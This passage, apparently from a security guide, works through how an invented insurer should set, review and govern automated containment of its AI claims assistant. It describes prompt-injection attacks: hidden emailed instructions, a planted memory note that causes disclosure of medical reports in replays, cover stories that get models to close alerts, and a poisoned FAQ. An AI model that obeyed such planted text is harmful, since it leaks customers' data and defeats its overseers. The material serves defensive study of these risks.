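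The first argument for requiring a person's approval is that automated defences can cause outages. *SecODD* (2026) describes a scenario in which staff are carrying out an approved data migration that renames large numbers of files on an important server. Mass renaming is typical of ransomware, so a security agent isolates the server, which takes down a service that customers use. The agent has no access to the schedule of planned changes, and a higher confidence score would not give it that information.

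An attacker may also deliberately provoke the defence into causing an outage. In Barnes's incidents, planted text that resembled ordinary security information led models to act on its contents in 15–25% of cases, while cruder commands worked in at most 7%. Planted text can also keep a defence from acting. In Canale's tests, attackers used cover stories to persuade models to close alerts, for example by claiming that an operations team had authorised a program for an urgent repair.

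The insurer's tool would be easy to trigger. Anyone can email the assistant a document with hidden instructions at almost no cost, and a suspension costs the insurer $2,000. The tool would correctly flag the email as malicious, but if the sender only wanted to stop the claims service, suspending the assistant would complete the attack. So *p* should be the probability of an attack that the action would stop.

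### Adding a cheaper action

Much of this conflict disappears if the tool can do something milder than suspend the assistant. Suppose it can hold outgoing mail from a flagged session until someone reads it. A mistaken hold costs $50, because one claimant waits and an employee reads a draft. The assistant could still alter records, so the insurer assumes a hold averts only three quarters of the loss.

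With *L* at $20,000, a hold averts $15,000, and its threshold is 50 / 15,050, or about 0.3%. All 109 flags meet that threshold. Holding the mail for each of them gains $130,000, compared with a $20,000 loss from suspensions.

Suspension now has to justify its extra cost over a hold. It costs $1,950 more when mistaken and averts $5,000 more when correct, so it is worthwhile only above 1,950 / 6,950, or about 28%. The same calculation for both values of *L* gives two thresholds each:

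| Situation | Hold mail above | Suspend above |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst can look soon (*L* = $20,000) | 0.3% | 28% |
| Nobody can look until morning (*L* = $100,000) | 0.07% | 7.2% |

The 20 flags with hidden instructions, at 35%, justify a suspension at any hour. The other 89, at 2.2%, justify only a hold, even at night, when suspending the assistant would have been better than doing nothing. A hold may cost more at night because nobody can release the mail, but even if it cost $500, its threshold would be below 1%.

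### Tiers of permission

Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, recommends setting an AI agent's independence separately for each kind of action, according to how much harm a mistake would do and whether somebody can undo it. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion may permanently destroy a legitimate message. Many organisations have not made such decisions. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 39% of organisations used generative AI for security work informally, with no policy.

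A simpler approach is to sort by type of threat. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) expects organisations to automate their response to well-understood threats, and to require approval for unclassified anomalies and for any action that restricts access. This protects users from lockouts, but every suspension would need approval, even at 3 a.m. when nobody is available to give it. Limiting the automated action can reduce the need for approval.

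Reversibility is the most important of these limits. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes that software gather data automatically, obtain approval for any configuration change, and never take an irreversible step without a person. The incident record also includes a script for undoing each action. But undoing an action does not undo all its effects. Staff can restore the assistant's credentials in a minute, but a claimant may already have spent the night without emergency accommodation.

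A scope limit reduces the harm from each mistake. Holding one session's mail inconveniences one claimant, while suspending the assistant affects all of them. A rate limit caps the total harm when many mistakes have the same cause, as they would in a storm. If the insurer allows two automatic suspensions a night, it can lose at most $4,000 a night to needless ones. An attacker could use up the allowance with decoys, so the tool should alert the on-call analyst when it reaches the limit.

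Some assets, such as the server that pays emergency claims, need protection from the automated defence. Microsoft lets customers exclude accounts and devices from automatic containment but advises against it because exclusions weaken the defence. An attacker who gains control of an excluded account could work undisturbed. The insurer can avoid this by having the tool immediately alert a person to suspicious activity on protected assets instead of ignoring it.

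Expiry times prevent a forgotten action from becoming permanent. Microsoft's automatic isolation of a device, for example, is time-limited. Lifting a suspension entirely after two hours would be dangerous if the attack were real. The insurer's tool could instead switch to the milder measure, which lets the assistant draft replies again but holds its mail.

An agent's permission to act alone should also expire. Zeltser argues that an agent should earn this permission through its record and keep it only until a set date. The permission might be withdrawn if the agent wrongly removes two messages in a quarter, and should be reconsidered after a significant change of model. *SecODD* likewise recommends suspending an agent's authority after repeated false positives on the same class of important asset. It also recommends requiring two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and reducing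 the agent's authority whenever information about planned changes is missing.

The insurer might combine these limits as follows:

| Permission | Actions | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Copy logs and memory; block a tool call; hold outgoing mail | One session where possible; only a person can release held mail |
| Automatic with strong evidence | Suspend the assistant's credentials | Two independent signals; twice a night; after two hours, mail hold only |
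| After approval | Reset memory; change permissions; roll back the model | Staff copy the evidence first and have a tested way to undo the change |
| Never by the tool | Delete emails or logs | None, because staff do this themselves |

At 02:14 the tool had only one signal, the volume of outgoing email. That signal did not identify which session was responsible, so under these permissions the tool would have held all of the assistant's mail and called the analyst.

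## How can responders tell whether an automated action was correct?

On the night of the storm, the hypothetical insurer's security tool suspended the claims assistant because outgoing email had exceeded a limit. By morning, staff knew that genuine claims had caused the surge and that an attacker had obtained a policy record during it. Managers could have evidence for calling the suspension either a false alarm or a success, because "correct" can mean several things.

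### Four tests of correctness

A review should answer four questions separately:

1. Was the activity malicious? Reviewers should use everything they know by now, including evidence that turned up after the action.
2. Was the action within policy? This depends on whether the rules in force at the time let the tool take that action against that target.
3. Was the action proportionate? Here reviewers should consider only the evidence available when the tool acted, and ask whether a milder step would have been enough.
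4. Did the action reduce harm? The answer has to include any harm that the action itself caused.

An automated action can be proportionate even when the activity it stops is harmless. In the insurer's earlier figures, 35% of flagged sessions that also contained hidden instructions were attacks, and suspension was worthwhile when the chance of an attack was above 28%. The insurer would therefore be right to allow these suspensions, even though nearly two thirds of them would affect harmless sessions.

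Whether an action was proportionate also depends on whether reviewers consider only the evidence the tool had or all the evidence the organisation had. The insurer's tool counted outgoing emails and had no information about the weather, but the mail server had been receiving storm claims since 23:30. Reviewers can fairly judge the tool by the inputs it had, but they should then ask whether the insurer ought to have given it better ones.

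### When security software stopped a business program

A case in *Stories from the SOC*, by the security company LevelBlue (formerly AT&T Cybersecurity), shows how the answers can differ. A customer's server ran security software from SentinelOne. One evening after business hours, the software flagged a program as trying to evade detection and rated it "malicious". The server's "Protect" policy let the software act without a person, so it killed and quarantined the program. Under a "Detect" policy, it would only have raised an alert.

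The next morning, the customer contacted LevelBlue. The program automated business processes, and the customer considered it too critical ever to be stopped. It had run on the same server under the same monitoring for several months, so the customer wanted to know why the software had suddenly acted against it.

LevelBlue could not explain the changed result because SentinelOne's method of rating programs is proprietary. It could only suggest that an update to the program or the detector might have been responsible. Reviewers can often work out which is more likely without the vendor's help. For example, if the program's file is identical to last month's copy and the detector was updated that afternoon, the detector update is the more likely cause.

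The program was harmless, and the automated action followed policy but did more harm than good. Whether the action was proportionate is debatable. An attempt to evade detection is a serious warning sign, but months of normal operation were evidence against an attack, and a person could have weighed that evidence. LevelBlue sells monitoring by human analysts, so the case suits its argument for human review, but it is still a useful example of an action that followed the rules exactly and was wrong.

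An automated action can also affect the wrong system during a real attack. Binalyze's *Human computer symbiosis building smarter faster incident response* describes an unnamed agency whose automated playbooks stopped an intruder from moving between machines. One playbook also isolated a system connected to dispatch and tracking, which caused about as much disruption as the attack. Judging only whether the automation worked overall would have hidden this mistake. The example is weak evidence because Binalyze sells investigation software and gives few details.

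The table adds two invented cases at the insurer:

| Case | Malicious? | Within policy? | Proportionate? | Reduced harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security software kills the LevelBlue customer's program | No | Yes | Debatable | No |
| A playbook isolates the agency's dispatch-linked system | Not on that system | Apparently | Unclear | No |
| The tool deletes a phishing email that it had permission only to hold | Yes | No | No, a hold was enough | Yes, but it destroyed evidence |
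| Somebody plants hidden instructions only to provoke a suspension, and succeeds | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the evidence then available | No |

### The missing counterfactual

To judge whether an action reduced harm, reviewers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They can't observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual, and a successful block removes most of the evidence about it.

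Suppose a defence blocks a login from an unfamiliar country. If an attacker was using a stolen password, there will be no stolen files or altered records to prove it. If an employee was logging in on holiday, they may try again the next day and never report the problem. Both cases leave the same short log entry, so the organisation undercounts both the attacks it stopped and the legitimate logins it blocked.

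The resulting uncertainty can be large. Suppose a tool makes 200 blocks. Staff confirm 20 as attacks, users successfully dispute five, and nobody knows about the other 175. The share of correct blocks could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the 175 was an attack, to 97.5%, if all were. A vendor might report 20 correct blocks out of 25 known cases, or 80%, but this would be misleading because attacks and mistakes come to light in different ways.

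### Estimating what would have happened

Reviewers can replay a blocked event in isolation. At 02:31, while the insurer's assistant was suspended, its mailbox received an email from the same claimant's address asking for the medical reports on the other customer's policy. Staff later replayed this email 50 times on an isolated copy of the assistant with made-up records. They gave the copy the permissions the assistant had that night and the note the attacker had planted in its memory.

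The copy discloses the reports in 41 of the 50 runs, or 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 90%. Without the planted note, it discloses them in three runs. The suspension therefore very probably prevented a second leak, although it came too late to stop the first. A replay can't show everything an attacker would have done next, and some malicious software behaves harmlessly when it detects a test environment.

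In audit mode, also called shadow mode, the detector flags activity without acting on it, so reviewers can see what follows each flag, but real attacks also go ahead. A compromise is to let the tool act on most flags but send a random tenth of the weak ones to an analyst. Because these are chosen at random, reviewers can compare them with the weak flags the tool acted on. The insurer has about 89 weak flags a month, so in a year it would send about 107 to an analyst, of which only two or three would be attacks. That would help it measure the harm from needless actions, but it would learn little about attacks.

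Responders sometimes learn only later whether an action was correct. A blocked website may appear on a list of criminal sites two weeks afterwards, or a customer may complain after a month. The insurer should allow a verdict of "unknown" and review the case again after, for example, 30 and 90 days. It should also check where any later evidence came from, because a list that copies the detector's own verdicts doesn't independently confirm them.

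Late labels can also help an attacker if the detector learns from them automatically. In the draft Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues describe an attacker who repeatedly triggers an alarm without disrupting the network. The model may learn to treat this behaviour as a false alarm and stop reporting it. They suggest either turning off this learning during operation or validating the data first.

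Responders can compare a blocked event with similar events that the tool did not block. Suppose the insurer's limit is 200 outgoing emails an hour. A night that peaks at 195 is much like one that peaks at 205, but the tool acts only on the second. If staff check 12 nights just below the limit and find no wrong disclosures, a high count alone looks like weak evidence of a leak. However, 12 clean nights are still compatible with leaks on as many as 22% of such nights, and an attacker who knows the limit will stay below it.

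### A review procedure

A review can combine these methods in six steps. The examples continue the invented case.

1. Freeze the record. Staff copy the alert, the action, its target and the state of the affected system before anyone changes a rule or restarts anything. They also save the versions of the detector and the policy, since either may change within days. Megas and colleagues advise preserving an AI system's logs, inputs, outputs and "decision chains".

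2. Recover the inputs and thresholds. Staff establish what the tool measured, over what period and against what limit. The insurer's tool acted because it counted 201 outgoing emails in an hour. Staff should also list relevant facts that the tool did not have, such as the number of incoming emails.

3. Test the stated reason against independent evidence. The mail server confirms the count, so the measurement was right. It also shows 203 incoming emails in the same hour, and nearly every reply matches one of them. The leaked reply was one email among 201, so the surge would have triggered the tool at almost the same moment without it. The storm explains the volume, and the inference from volume to attack was wrong.

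4. Look for other causes. A wrong reason does not prove that the system was safe. Staff list the possible explanations and look for an observation that would distinguish them. A software fault might have sent duplicate replies, for example, but the mail server shows none. The script that compares policy numbers then finds the one wrong lookup, which the tool had not detected.

5. Decide whether to keep, narrow or reverse the action. Staff should use the current evidence for this, even if the original action was a mistake. The decision also depends on who has the authority to make it.

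6. Record a verdict on each of the four tests, with the evidence, the reviewer's confidence and a date for another look. A single field marked "true positive" or "false positive" would lose most of what the review found.

In a live incident, the analyst cannot wait for a complete investigation before taking the fifth step. The analyst should make a provisional decision within minutes and revise it as the other steps produce evidence.

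### The risk of reversing too early

Suppose the analyst learns at 02:50 that a storm has hit the region. The storm explains the surge, and claimants need help, but restoring the assistant at once could lead to a disclosure. The planted note is still in its memory, and the attacker's second email is waiting in the mailbox. In the replays, that combination led to a disclosure about four times in five.

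An innocent explanation for an alert removes one reason to suspect an attack, but it does not rule out an attack that the alert did not measure. Before restoring the assistant, the analyst should run the script that looks for wrong disclosures and check the memory for recent changes. The script may take only a few minutes, so the delay does far less harm than leaving the assistant off until morning.

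Narrowing the action is often better than reversing it completely. The analyst could let the assistant draft replies again with its memory off, but hold each draft until someone has read it. The analyst should also decide beforehand what would lead to another suspension, such as a draft that contains a different customer's policy number.

A correction to a detection rule can also go too far. After a false alarm, staff often add an exclusion, which tells the detector to ignore that program or pattern. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exclusions accumulate and persist in repositories of detection rules. If the LevelBlue customer excluded anything with its program's name, an attacker could avoid detection by giving malware the same name. An exclusion for one exact version of the file, with an expiry date, would be safer.

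### A model's account of its own decision

The insurer's tool applies a fixed limit, so its log contains the actual reason for the suspension. A language-model agent can also generate an explanation, often a much more detailed one, but that explanation does not prove how the agent reached its verdict.

When someone asks a model to explain a decision, it produces the explanation as it does any other text, by writing a likely continuation of its input, which here contains the alert, the verdict and the question. It has no dependable record of its internal calculations, so the explanation may be accurate or may be a plausible justification that had no part in the decision. Reasoning that the model wrote before the verdict is better evidence because it can affect the verdict, but it may also leave out something that mattered.

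Reviewers can test an explanation by changing the facts it mentions and rerunning the agent. Suppose a triage agent recommends suspending the assistant "because it wrote to an unfamiliar address". The agent recommends suspension in 48 of 50 reruns with the same evidence, and in 47 of 50 when staff replace the address with a familiar one. When they reduce the number of emails to a normal level, it recommends suspension in only five. The recommendation therefore depended mainly on the number of emails, and the address made little difference.

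An explanation can also contain false statements. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that Banstola, Irving and colleagues built for a university's SOC. One of the assistant's reports cited an indicator of attack that appeared in no alert or tool result. The paper also cites a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced inaccuracies. The rule that AI reading logs must support every finding with a saved entry should therefore apply to explanations too.

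### Do analysts defer to the machine?

Human review helps only if the reviewer is willing and able to disagree. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. An analyst makes an error of commission by confirming a needless suspension, and an error of omission by never looking for the leak because the tool flagged only volume.

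According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact log entry may therefore help an analyst more than a page of explanation. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. The insurer could show reviewers the raw records and have them write a provisional verdict before revealing the tool's conclusion.

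Much of this evidence comes from outside security, including a systematic review of clinical decision support. Experiments on security analysts are less common. *Cry Wolf* (2020) noted that intrusion detectors often had false-alarm rates above 95% and that research had linked high rates to worse human performance, but that there were few quantitative experiments on analysts. It offered a platform for such experiments and a set of real alerts from a university, including both true and false alarms. Six years later, Chowdhury and Tanvir write that there are still few studies of how confidence signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate.

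*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant judged alerts with four styles of AI explanation. The software recorded each time a participant changed an initial judgement after reading an explanation. This count measures how much an explanation influences people. Researchers can tell whether that influence is good only if they also count corrected mistakes separately from new ones.

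Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent tested deference more directly, through artificial errors. Analysts did not tend to approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts automatically. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the vendor and mainly concerns errors of commission. A wrong "harmless" verdict may be more dangerous, because it gives the analyst less reason to look further.

In the 14-month university study, two doctoral students worked as analysts in the SOC, and other analysts could use the AI assistant on real tickets during the last four months. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted reports but could not change any system. When analysts used it on a case, they reused its output in more than 90% of the closing reports. It saved the heaviest users an estimated 30–50% of the time per ticket, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took manually.

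High reuse could reflect good reports, automation bias or both. Banstola and colleagues attribute it largely to how easily analysts could verify the output, which followed the format of a manual report and later included screenshots of each lookup. But use was voluntary and there was no control group, so we cannot tell from the study how many mistakes analysts would have made without the assistant. A human override does not by itself prove that the assistant was wrong. In seven cases the assistant judged an alert malicious and the analyst judged it benign, but only one of these was a clear error by the assistant.

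In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), SOC staff ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucination, and worried particularly about attacks that a trusted model might dismiss. The study proposes an experiment in which junior and senior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a model whose explanations and confidence scores vary. Until someone runs it, organisations should test their own reviewers.

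### Auditing a sample

An organisation that makes thousands of automated decisions cannot review each one in depth, but it can estimate the error rate from a random sample. Suppose the insurer has a separate filter that blocks 5,000 incoming emails a month. Staff investigate a random 200 of these and find that six were genuine. The estimated error rate is 6/200, or 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. The filter therefore probably blocks about 150 genuine emails a month, but the number could be as low as 50 or as high as 300.

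Reviewing four times as many emails makes the interval only about half as wide. If staff reviewed 800 emails and found 24 errors, the estimate would still be 3%, with an interval of about 2% to 4%.

The sample has to be random. If staff review only the blocks that people complained about, they will overestimate the error rate, and if they choose cases with clear evidence, they will probably underestimate it. Even in a random sample, reviewers may miss errors because they defer to the filter, a tendency called automation bias. If they missed half its mistakes, the six errors they found represent 12, and the estimate should be 6%. The insurer can reduce this risk by mixing in delivered emails, hiding the filter's verdicts and having two people judge some of the cases independently.

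This method is much less useful for finding rare attacks that a tool misses. The insurer's assistant handles 100,000 sessions a month, and the tool misses one of the ten attacks among them. A random sample of 200 unflagged sessions has only about a 0.2% chance of including that attack. If staff find no attacks in the sample, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1.5% of unflagged sessions are attacks, which would still allow about 1,500 missed attacks.

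Injecting synthetic attacks is a better way to measure missed attacks, because the testers know in advance which attacks should be detected. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method for doing this in a SOC. To test whether the method could detect a difference in the accuracy of analysts' reports, its experiment compared two setups that displayed the same attack alerts, one with fewer irrelevant alerts. If the insurer injected 50 synthetic attacks and the tool caught 45, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with an interval of about 79% to 96%. This estimate would apply only to attacks like those injected.

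### Human review in the Cyber AI Profile

The draft Cyber AI Profile spreads its advice on reviewing AI defences across many entries. Megas and colleagues recommend that policies include human review to catch false positives and false negatives before anyone makes a risk decision. Some actions that take effect in seconds cannot wait for this review, so the insurer would have to review them afterwards. The profile also recommends that people validate incident reports involving AI defences and check AI estimates of an incident's scope against known facts.

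Megas and colleagues want organisations to escalate misclassified incidents to analysts. They also want organisations to evaluate how the AI defence performed after each incident, including its false positives, and to describe this in the final report. Organisations should also check regularly whether reducing false positives has led to more missed attacks.

Megas and colleagues propose measuring precision, recall (the share of real attacks that the tool catches) and the human override rate. They warn that accuracy often gives an incomplete picture. At the insurer, a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate, because only ten of the 100,000 sessions are attacks.

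The override rate is the easiest of the three to collect but the hardest to interpret. The draft sensibly treats a high rate as feedback that organisations should analyse, but a low rate needs analysis too. If the insurer's analysts override 2% of verdicts, the tool may be right 98% of the time, or the analysts may rarely check its verdicts. The insurer can find out by planting 20 wrong verdicts in a safe exercise. If analysts catch 18, that would suggest the low rate reflects an accurate tool, whereas catching only four would suggest they often miss its mistakes.

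The draft does not set a target for override rates or specify how many decisions to audit. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical work, which fits the draft's emphasis on human review.

### The verdict on the suspension

The insurer's reviewers can now complete their record:

| Test | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
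| Was the activity malicious? | The surge was not, but one email in it was | Matching incoming claims; the hidden instruction |
| Was the action within policy? | Yes | The insurer had given the tool permission months earlier |
| Was it proportionate? | No | One weak signal during a storm, when a mail hold would have been enough |
| Did it reduce harm? | Very probably, compared with no action | A second disclosure in 41 of 50 replays |

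Suspending the assistant during a storm costs the insurer $20,000, even when it stops an attack. If stopping an attack saves $100,000, the suspension was proportionate only if the probability of an attack was at least 20%. Flags without hidden instructions were attacks only 2.2% of the time, so the suspension was disproportionate. Acting on this evidence would have been just as wrong if the attacker's email had happened to arrive the following night.

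The estimate of harm is more favourable to the suspension. If the second leak would have cost $100,000, an 82% chance of preventing it was worth $82,000, well above the cost of the suspension. A mail hold would probably have stopped the same reply while letting the assistant keep drafting others. The analyst's decision to keep the assistant suspended after 02:20 needs its own review, because by then a person was responsible for the outage.

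The insurer should count the suspension as an error when it adjusts the email limit. If it counts the suspension as a success, it may keep or tighten a limit that detects storms rather than leaks. A better rule would compare outgoing emails with incoming ones, and a separate check on policy numbers would look for leaks directly.

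## Who decides: security staff, the model owner or the vendor?

After 02:20, the analyst at the invented insurer kept the claims assistant suspended. The security tool had permission to suspend it, but the insurer had never written down, in its plan or elsewhere, who could extend the suspension, reverse it or restart the assistant. The model owner, who is responsible for the assistant's purpose and behaviour, learned of the outage in the morning, and nobody had told the provider.

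### What each party knows and wants

Security staff understand attackers and know how to preserve evidence, but they may not know what is normal for a claims desk, for example that many claimants write from a relative's email account. Managers also tend to judge security staff by breaches rather than outages, which gives the staff more reason to stop a system than to keep it running.

The model owner knows what the assistant usually does and how its absence affects the business. At the insurer, the owner would have recognised storm traffic at once. But the owner also has claims targets to meet, which encourages optimism about restarting. The owner's engineers may also have little experience of emergencies. In an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, from the May 2026 workshop, Saul points out that the people who know a model's history may never have taken part in an incident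 response.

The provider controls the model, its built-in safeguards and some of the logs. It may also notice an attack first, because it can compare events across many customers. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current edition of SP 800-61, makes this point about service providers in general. It adds that customers should allow for a malicious employee at the provider or an attacker who has compromised it.

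A provider also has a commercial interest in finding that its model worked properly. The Japanese AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical call centre where an attacker plants an instruction in the AI's list of frequently asked questions, and the AI starts telling customers that all returns are free. The model's developer replies that the model is functioning normally, and the company that adapted it finds nothing wrong in its own logs. The call centre's owner cannot work out who is responsible and suspends its use of AI. Both replies could be honest, since the attacker changed a document and not the model.

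### A responsibility matrix and its gaps

Organisations often divide such work with a responsibility matrix, also called a RACI matrix after its four labels. The responsible person does the task, and the accountable person has the final say and answers for the result. People marked "consulted" give advice, and people marked "informed" only hear about it. By convention, each task has exactly one accountable person. The Coalition for Secure AI gives this example for AI incidents:

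| Activity | Incident commander | AI/ML engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Technical investigation | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| External communications | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
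| Post-mortem report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The commander therefore decides whether to take a model offline, and the engineer carries out the decision. This arrangement is clear and gives the decision to someone who can weigh advice from several specialists.

But the matrix would not have helped much at 02:14, because it has no column for the SOC and so gives the only person on duty no part in declaring the incident or stopping the model. It also has no column for the business owner, whose department bears the cost of stopping. The Coalition does want security analysts and business stakeholders on the response team, and it tells readers to tailor the matrix, so they were probably left out because the example is short. An insurer that copied the matrix unchanged would also have to consult a lawyer before stopping the model, which would be too slow for a leak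 that took 30 seconds.

Another problem is that the same engineer investigates, is accountable for the investigation and writes the post-mortem report. If this engineer gave the assistant access to every policy record, the insurer would be asking them to judge their own decision. The matrix also has no row for restarting the model and no column for its provider.

The Coalition's framework has a separate matrix for the SOC, but it covers only the writing and upkeep of playbooks. SOC staff are both responsible and accountable for implementing a playbook's steps. Product managers, the closest role to a business owner, are accountable for defining severity and priority. They therefore influence how staff treat a type of incident, but have no say in a particular decision to stop a system. One row covers "revocation", which here means withdrawing an old playbook, not an agent's credentials.

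Three of the eight rows in the SOC matrix are also incomplete. Nobody is responsible for version control, and nobody is accountable for digitally signing playbooks or for connecting them to the software that runs them. The last gap is the most serious, because connecting a playbook to that software gives it the power to disable accounts.

### Fault and command

Better columns may not be enough, because Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, argues that no standard matrix settles who owns a harmful action that an agent took by itself. The candidates include the model, the author of the prompt, the owner of the tool's specification and the manager who approved the system. Three things contributed to the leak at the insurer: the model followed a stranger's instructions, an engineer had given it access to every policy, and a manager had approved the launch.

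Iyer tested this argument on paper, comparing conventional software teams, hybrid teams, and "AI-native" teams whose agents act without approval for each step. Iyer scored how well each type's usual arrangements would detect, contain and escalate a set of failures. Each ability scored 0 to 2, and a total of 2 or less counted as low coverage. Conventional and hybrid teams had no cases of low coverage, while AI-native teams had five out of 15. In four of those five, nobody clearly owned the problem.

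This result follows largely from an assumption. Iyer defined AI-native teams as lacking named owners for three areas: what each tool is supposed to do, the sequence of an agent's actions, and the point where another team uses the agent's output. When Iyer added those owners and changed nothing else, all five low scores disappeared. The study therefore does not show how common the gap is. Three engineering managers recognised most of the failures from practice, which is only weak support. The calculation does suggest that naming the owners would be a low-effort remedy.

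Six government agencies from five countries take a similar view in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026), a co-author, announced on 1 May. The agencies describe several AI agents that jointly approve payments or update records. An error in such a system results from a chain of small decisions, and scattered logs make it hard to explain the outcome or assign responsibility. The agencies recommend that policies define legal accountability and risk ownership, and that organisations clearly assign responsibility for errors. They also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

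The guidance leaves each organisation to decide whom to name. It also advises using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. The insurer's assistant reads medical histories, which goes against the agencies' advice, so the policy should name whoever accepted that risk.

A good reply to Iyer's argument is that an organisation can assign command during an incident even when it cannot assign fault. A fire officer can order people out of a building before anyone knows who caused the fire. The insurer can likewise decide today who may suspend the assistant, even if it argues for months about the engineer's permission settings. Iyer's own list of failures separates an incident with no accountable owner from an "authority gap", in which an alarm sounds but nobody has the power to roll the system back. One sentence in a policy can close the authority gap, and SP 800-61 calls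 for a policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down technology.

Analysts with the authority to stop a system will still hesitate if the insurer charges the cost of every outage to whoever ordered it. Microsoft advises that nobody should be penalised for raising an alarm, because an unnecessary escalation does little harm, while a late one can do a great deal. The insurer should extend that protection to anyone who stops a system in good faith.

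Some repairs also need an owner after the emergency. Suppose the assistant wrongly records claims as refused, and the payments system closes them. Restoring the assistant doesn't reopen the claims. The assistant's team has fixed its system, and the payments team sees only that its software followed the record. Iyer recommends that the two teams jointly name an owner with authority to correct records on both sides.

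Outside the organisation, responsibility is likely to fall on the deployer. Iyer cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The AI Safety Institute points to a United Nations model law on automated contracts, which attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agree otherwise. The model law applies only in countries that adopt it. The Institute worries that this rule could give too much responsibility to users, who cannot see inside the model. The insurer should assume that it will have to answer for the assistant's promises, and settle any claim against the provider afterwards.

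### Three ways to divide the power to stop

An organisation could let security staff stop any system at once. In the invented incident, this would have given the analyst clear authority, and the suspension would still have blocked the attacker's second email at 02:31. But security staff do not bear the loss of business when a system stops, so they may stop systems too readily. Owners who have lost a night's business to a false alarm may press for exclusions or connect new agents without telling the SOC.

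Another arrangement requires the owner to approve any stop. This protects the business from needless outages but gives the attacker more time. Suppose the SOC had phoned the owner at 02:14 and the owner had needed 20 minutes to wake up, log in and decide. The assistant would have read the second email three minutes before the decision, and in the replays that email led to a disclosure 82% of the time. The owner may also resist stopping a system they have promised their managers will succeed.

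In the third arrangement, security staff may stop a system for a fixed period, after which the owner and the incident commander decide together. The insurer could use two hours, the limit it already sets for automatic suspensions. That would probably be long enough to limit the damage but not to explain its cause. Microsoft tries to reduce active harm within the first hour, spends the next 24 hours on wider analysis, and allows longer for a lasting fix. The owner and commander must therefore expect to decide with incomplete evidence.

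A time limit on the stop can fail in two ways. Security staff may renew the stop every two hours until it is effectively permanent. If the assistant restarts automatically when the time runs out, an attacker only has to wait. The insurer can avoid both problems by requiring the commander to approve every renewal and by making the mail hold the default if nobody decides.

The time-limited stop looks like the best choice for most organisations if an owner and a commander are on call. Without them, the stop either continues indefinitely or ends in a restart that nobody supervises. A small company that cannot staff a night rota should rely more on the mail hold.

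The owner can also give much of their approval in advance by recording in the insurer's containment decision tree which losses are acceptable. In March, for example, the owner can agree to a two-hour suspension in October. The owner might set a different limit for known storm nights, when a suspension costs ten times as much. The analyst then has the owner's consent without having to phone.

One person should be able to stop the assistant, but the owner and the commander should both agree before it sends mail again. The owner can judge whether the business needs it back, and the commander can judge whether staff have removed the cause. They must be two different people, or the second approval adds nothing. If they disagree, an executive should decide, since otherwise either could keep the assistant off indefinitely. The analyst can still relax a suspension to a mail hold without approval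 from the owner or commander, because a person checks every reply during a hold.

### Who reviews an AI defence?

Suppose the insurer replaces its fixed email limit with an AI agent that decides when to suspend the assistant. The security team would own this agent, use it every night and judge whether its suspensions were right. A claims manager would have to complain to the same team that chose the agent. That team would have little incentive to record needless suspensions as errors, and might not notice attacks the agent had dismissed.

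The AI Safety Institute's future plans go further, with an "AI as an Incident Judge" that would work out the cause of an incident, choose the narrowest containment that will work, and learn from the results. Narrow containment could spare the insurer a complete outage. But if the system wrongly concludes that a suspension prevented a leak, it may learn to suspend more often, so someone outside that loop has to check its conclusions.

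At the insurer, internal audit or the risk department should lead the review, and the model owner should give evidence about what the suspensions cost. The reviewers should choose the sample of decisions themselves, including cases where the agent did nothing. They also need the power to reduce the agent's permissions, or the security team could ignore their findings. Analysts can explain the evidence to auditors who know little about attacks, without choosing the cases or writing the verdict.

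The vendor that sold the agent should supply information but not decide, because it has an interest in defending its product. For an independent technical view, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges. They also recommend using several independent monitors to compare an agent's reports with system logs, regularly testing whether an agent can get past its safeguards, and barring agents from changing their own privileges. One of the ten October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA is to validate and secure the monitors themselves.

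The six agencies also suggest that redundant agents check each other's output. This helps if the agents fail in different ways. If they use the same model, a planted sentence that misleads one could well mislead the other, so the insurer should not count their agreement as two independent signals.

The defensive agent can also become the system under investigation, for example if an attacker's email causes it to close an alert. The commander should then be able to switch it off like any other agent. The insurer should keep the old email limit ready as a fallback, because the SOC will be reluctant to switch off the agent if it is the only defence.

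### What the provider and deployer owe each other

The Coalition for Secure AI divides duties between providers and "consumers", who include application developers and organisations that use AI. Providers should make the basic model robust, train it to behave safely, secure the computers it runs on and build in standard guardrails. Consumers should control the prompts and context, filter what passes through the application, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

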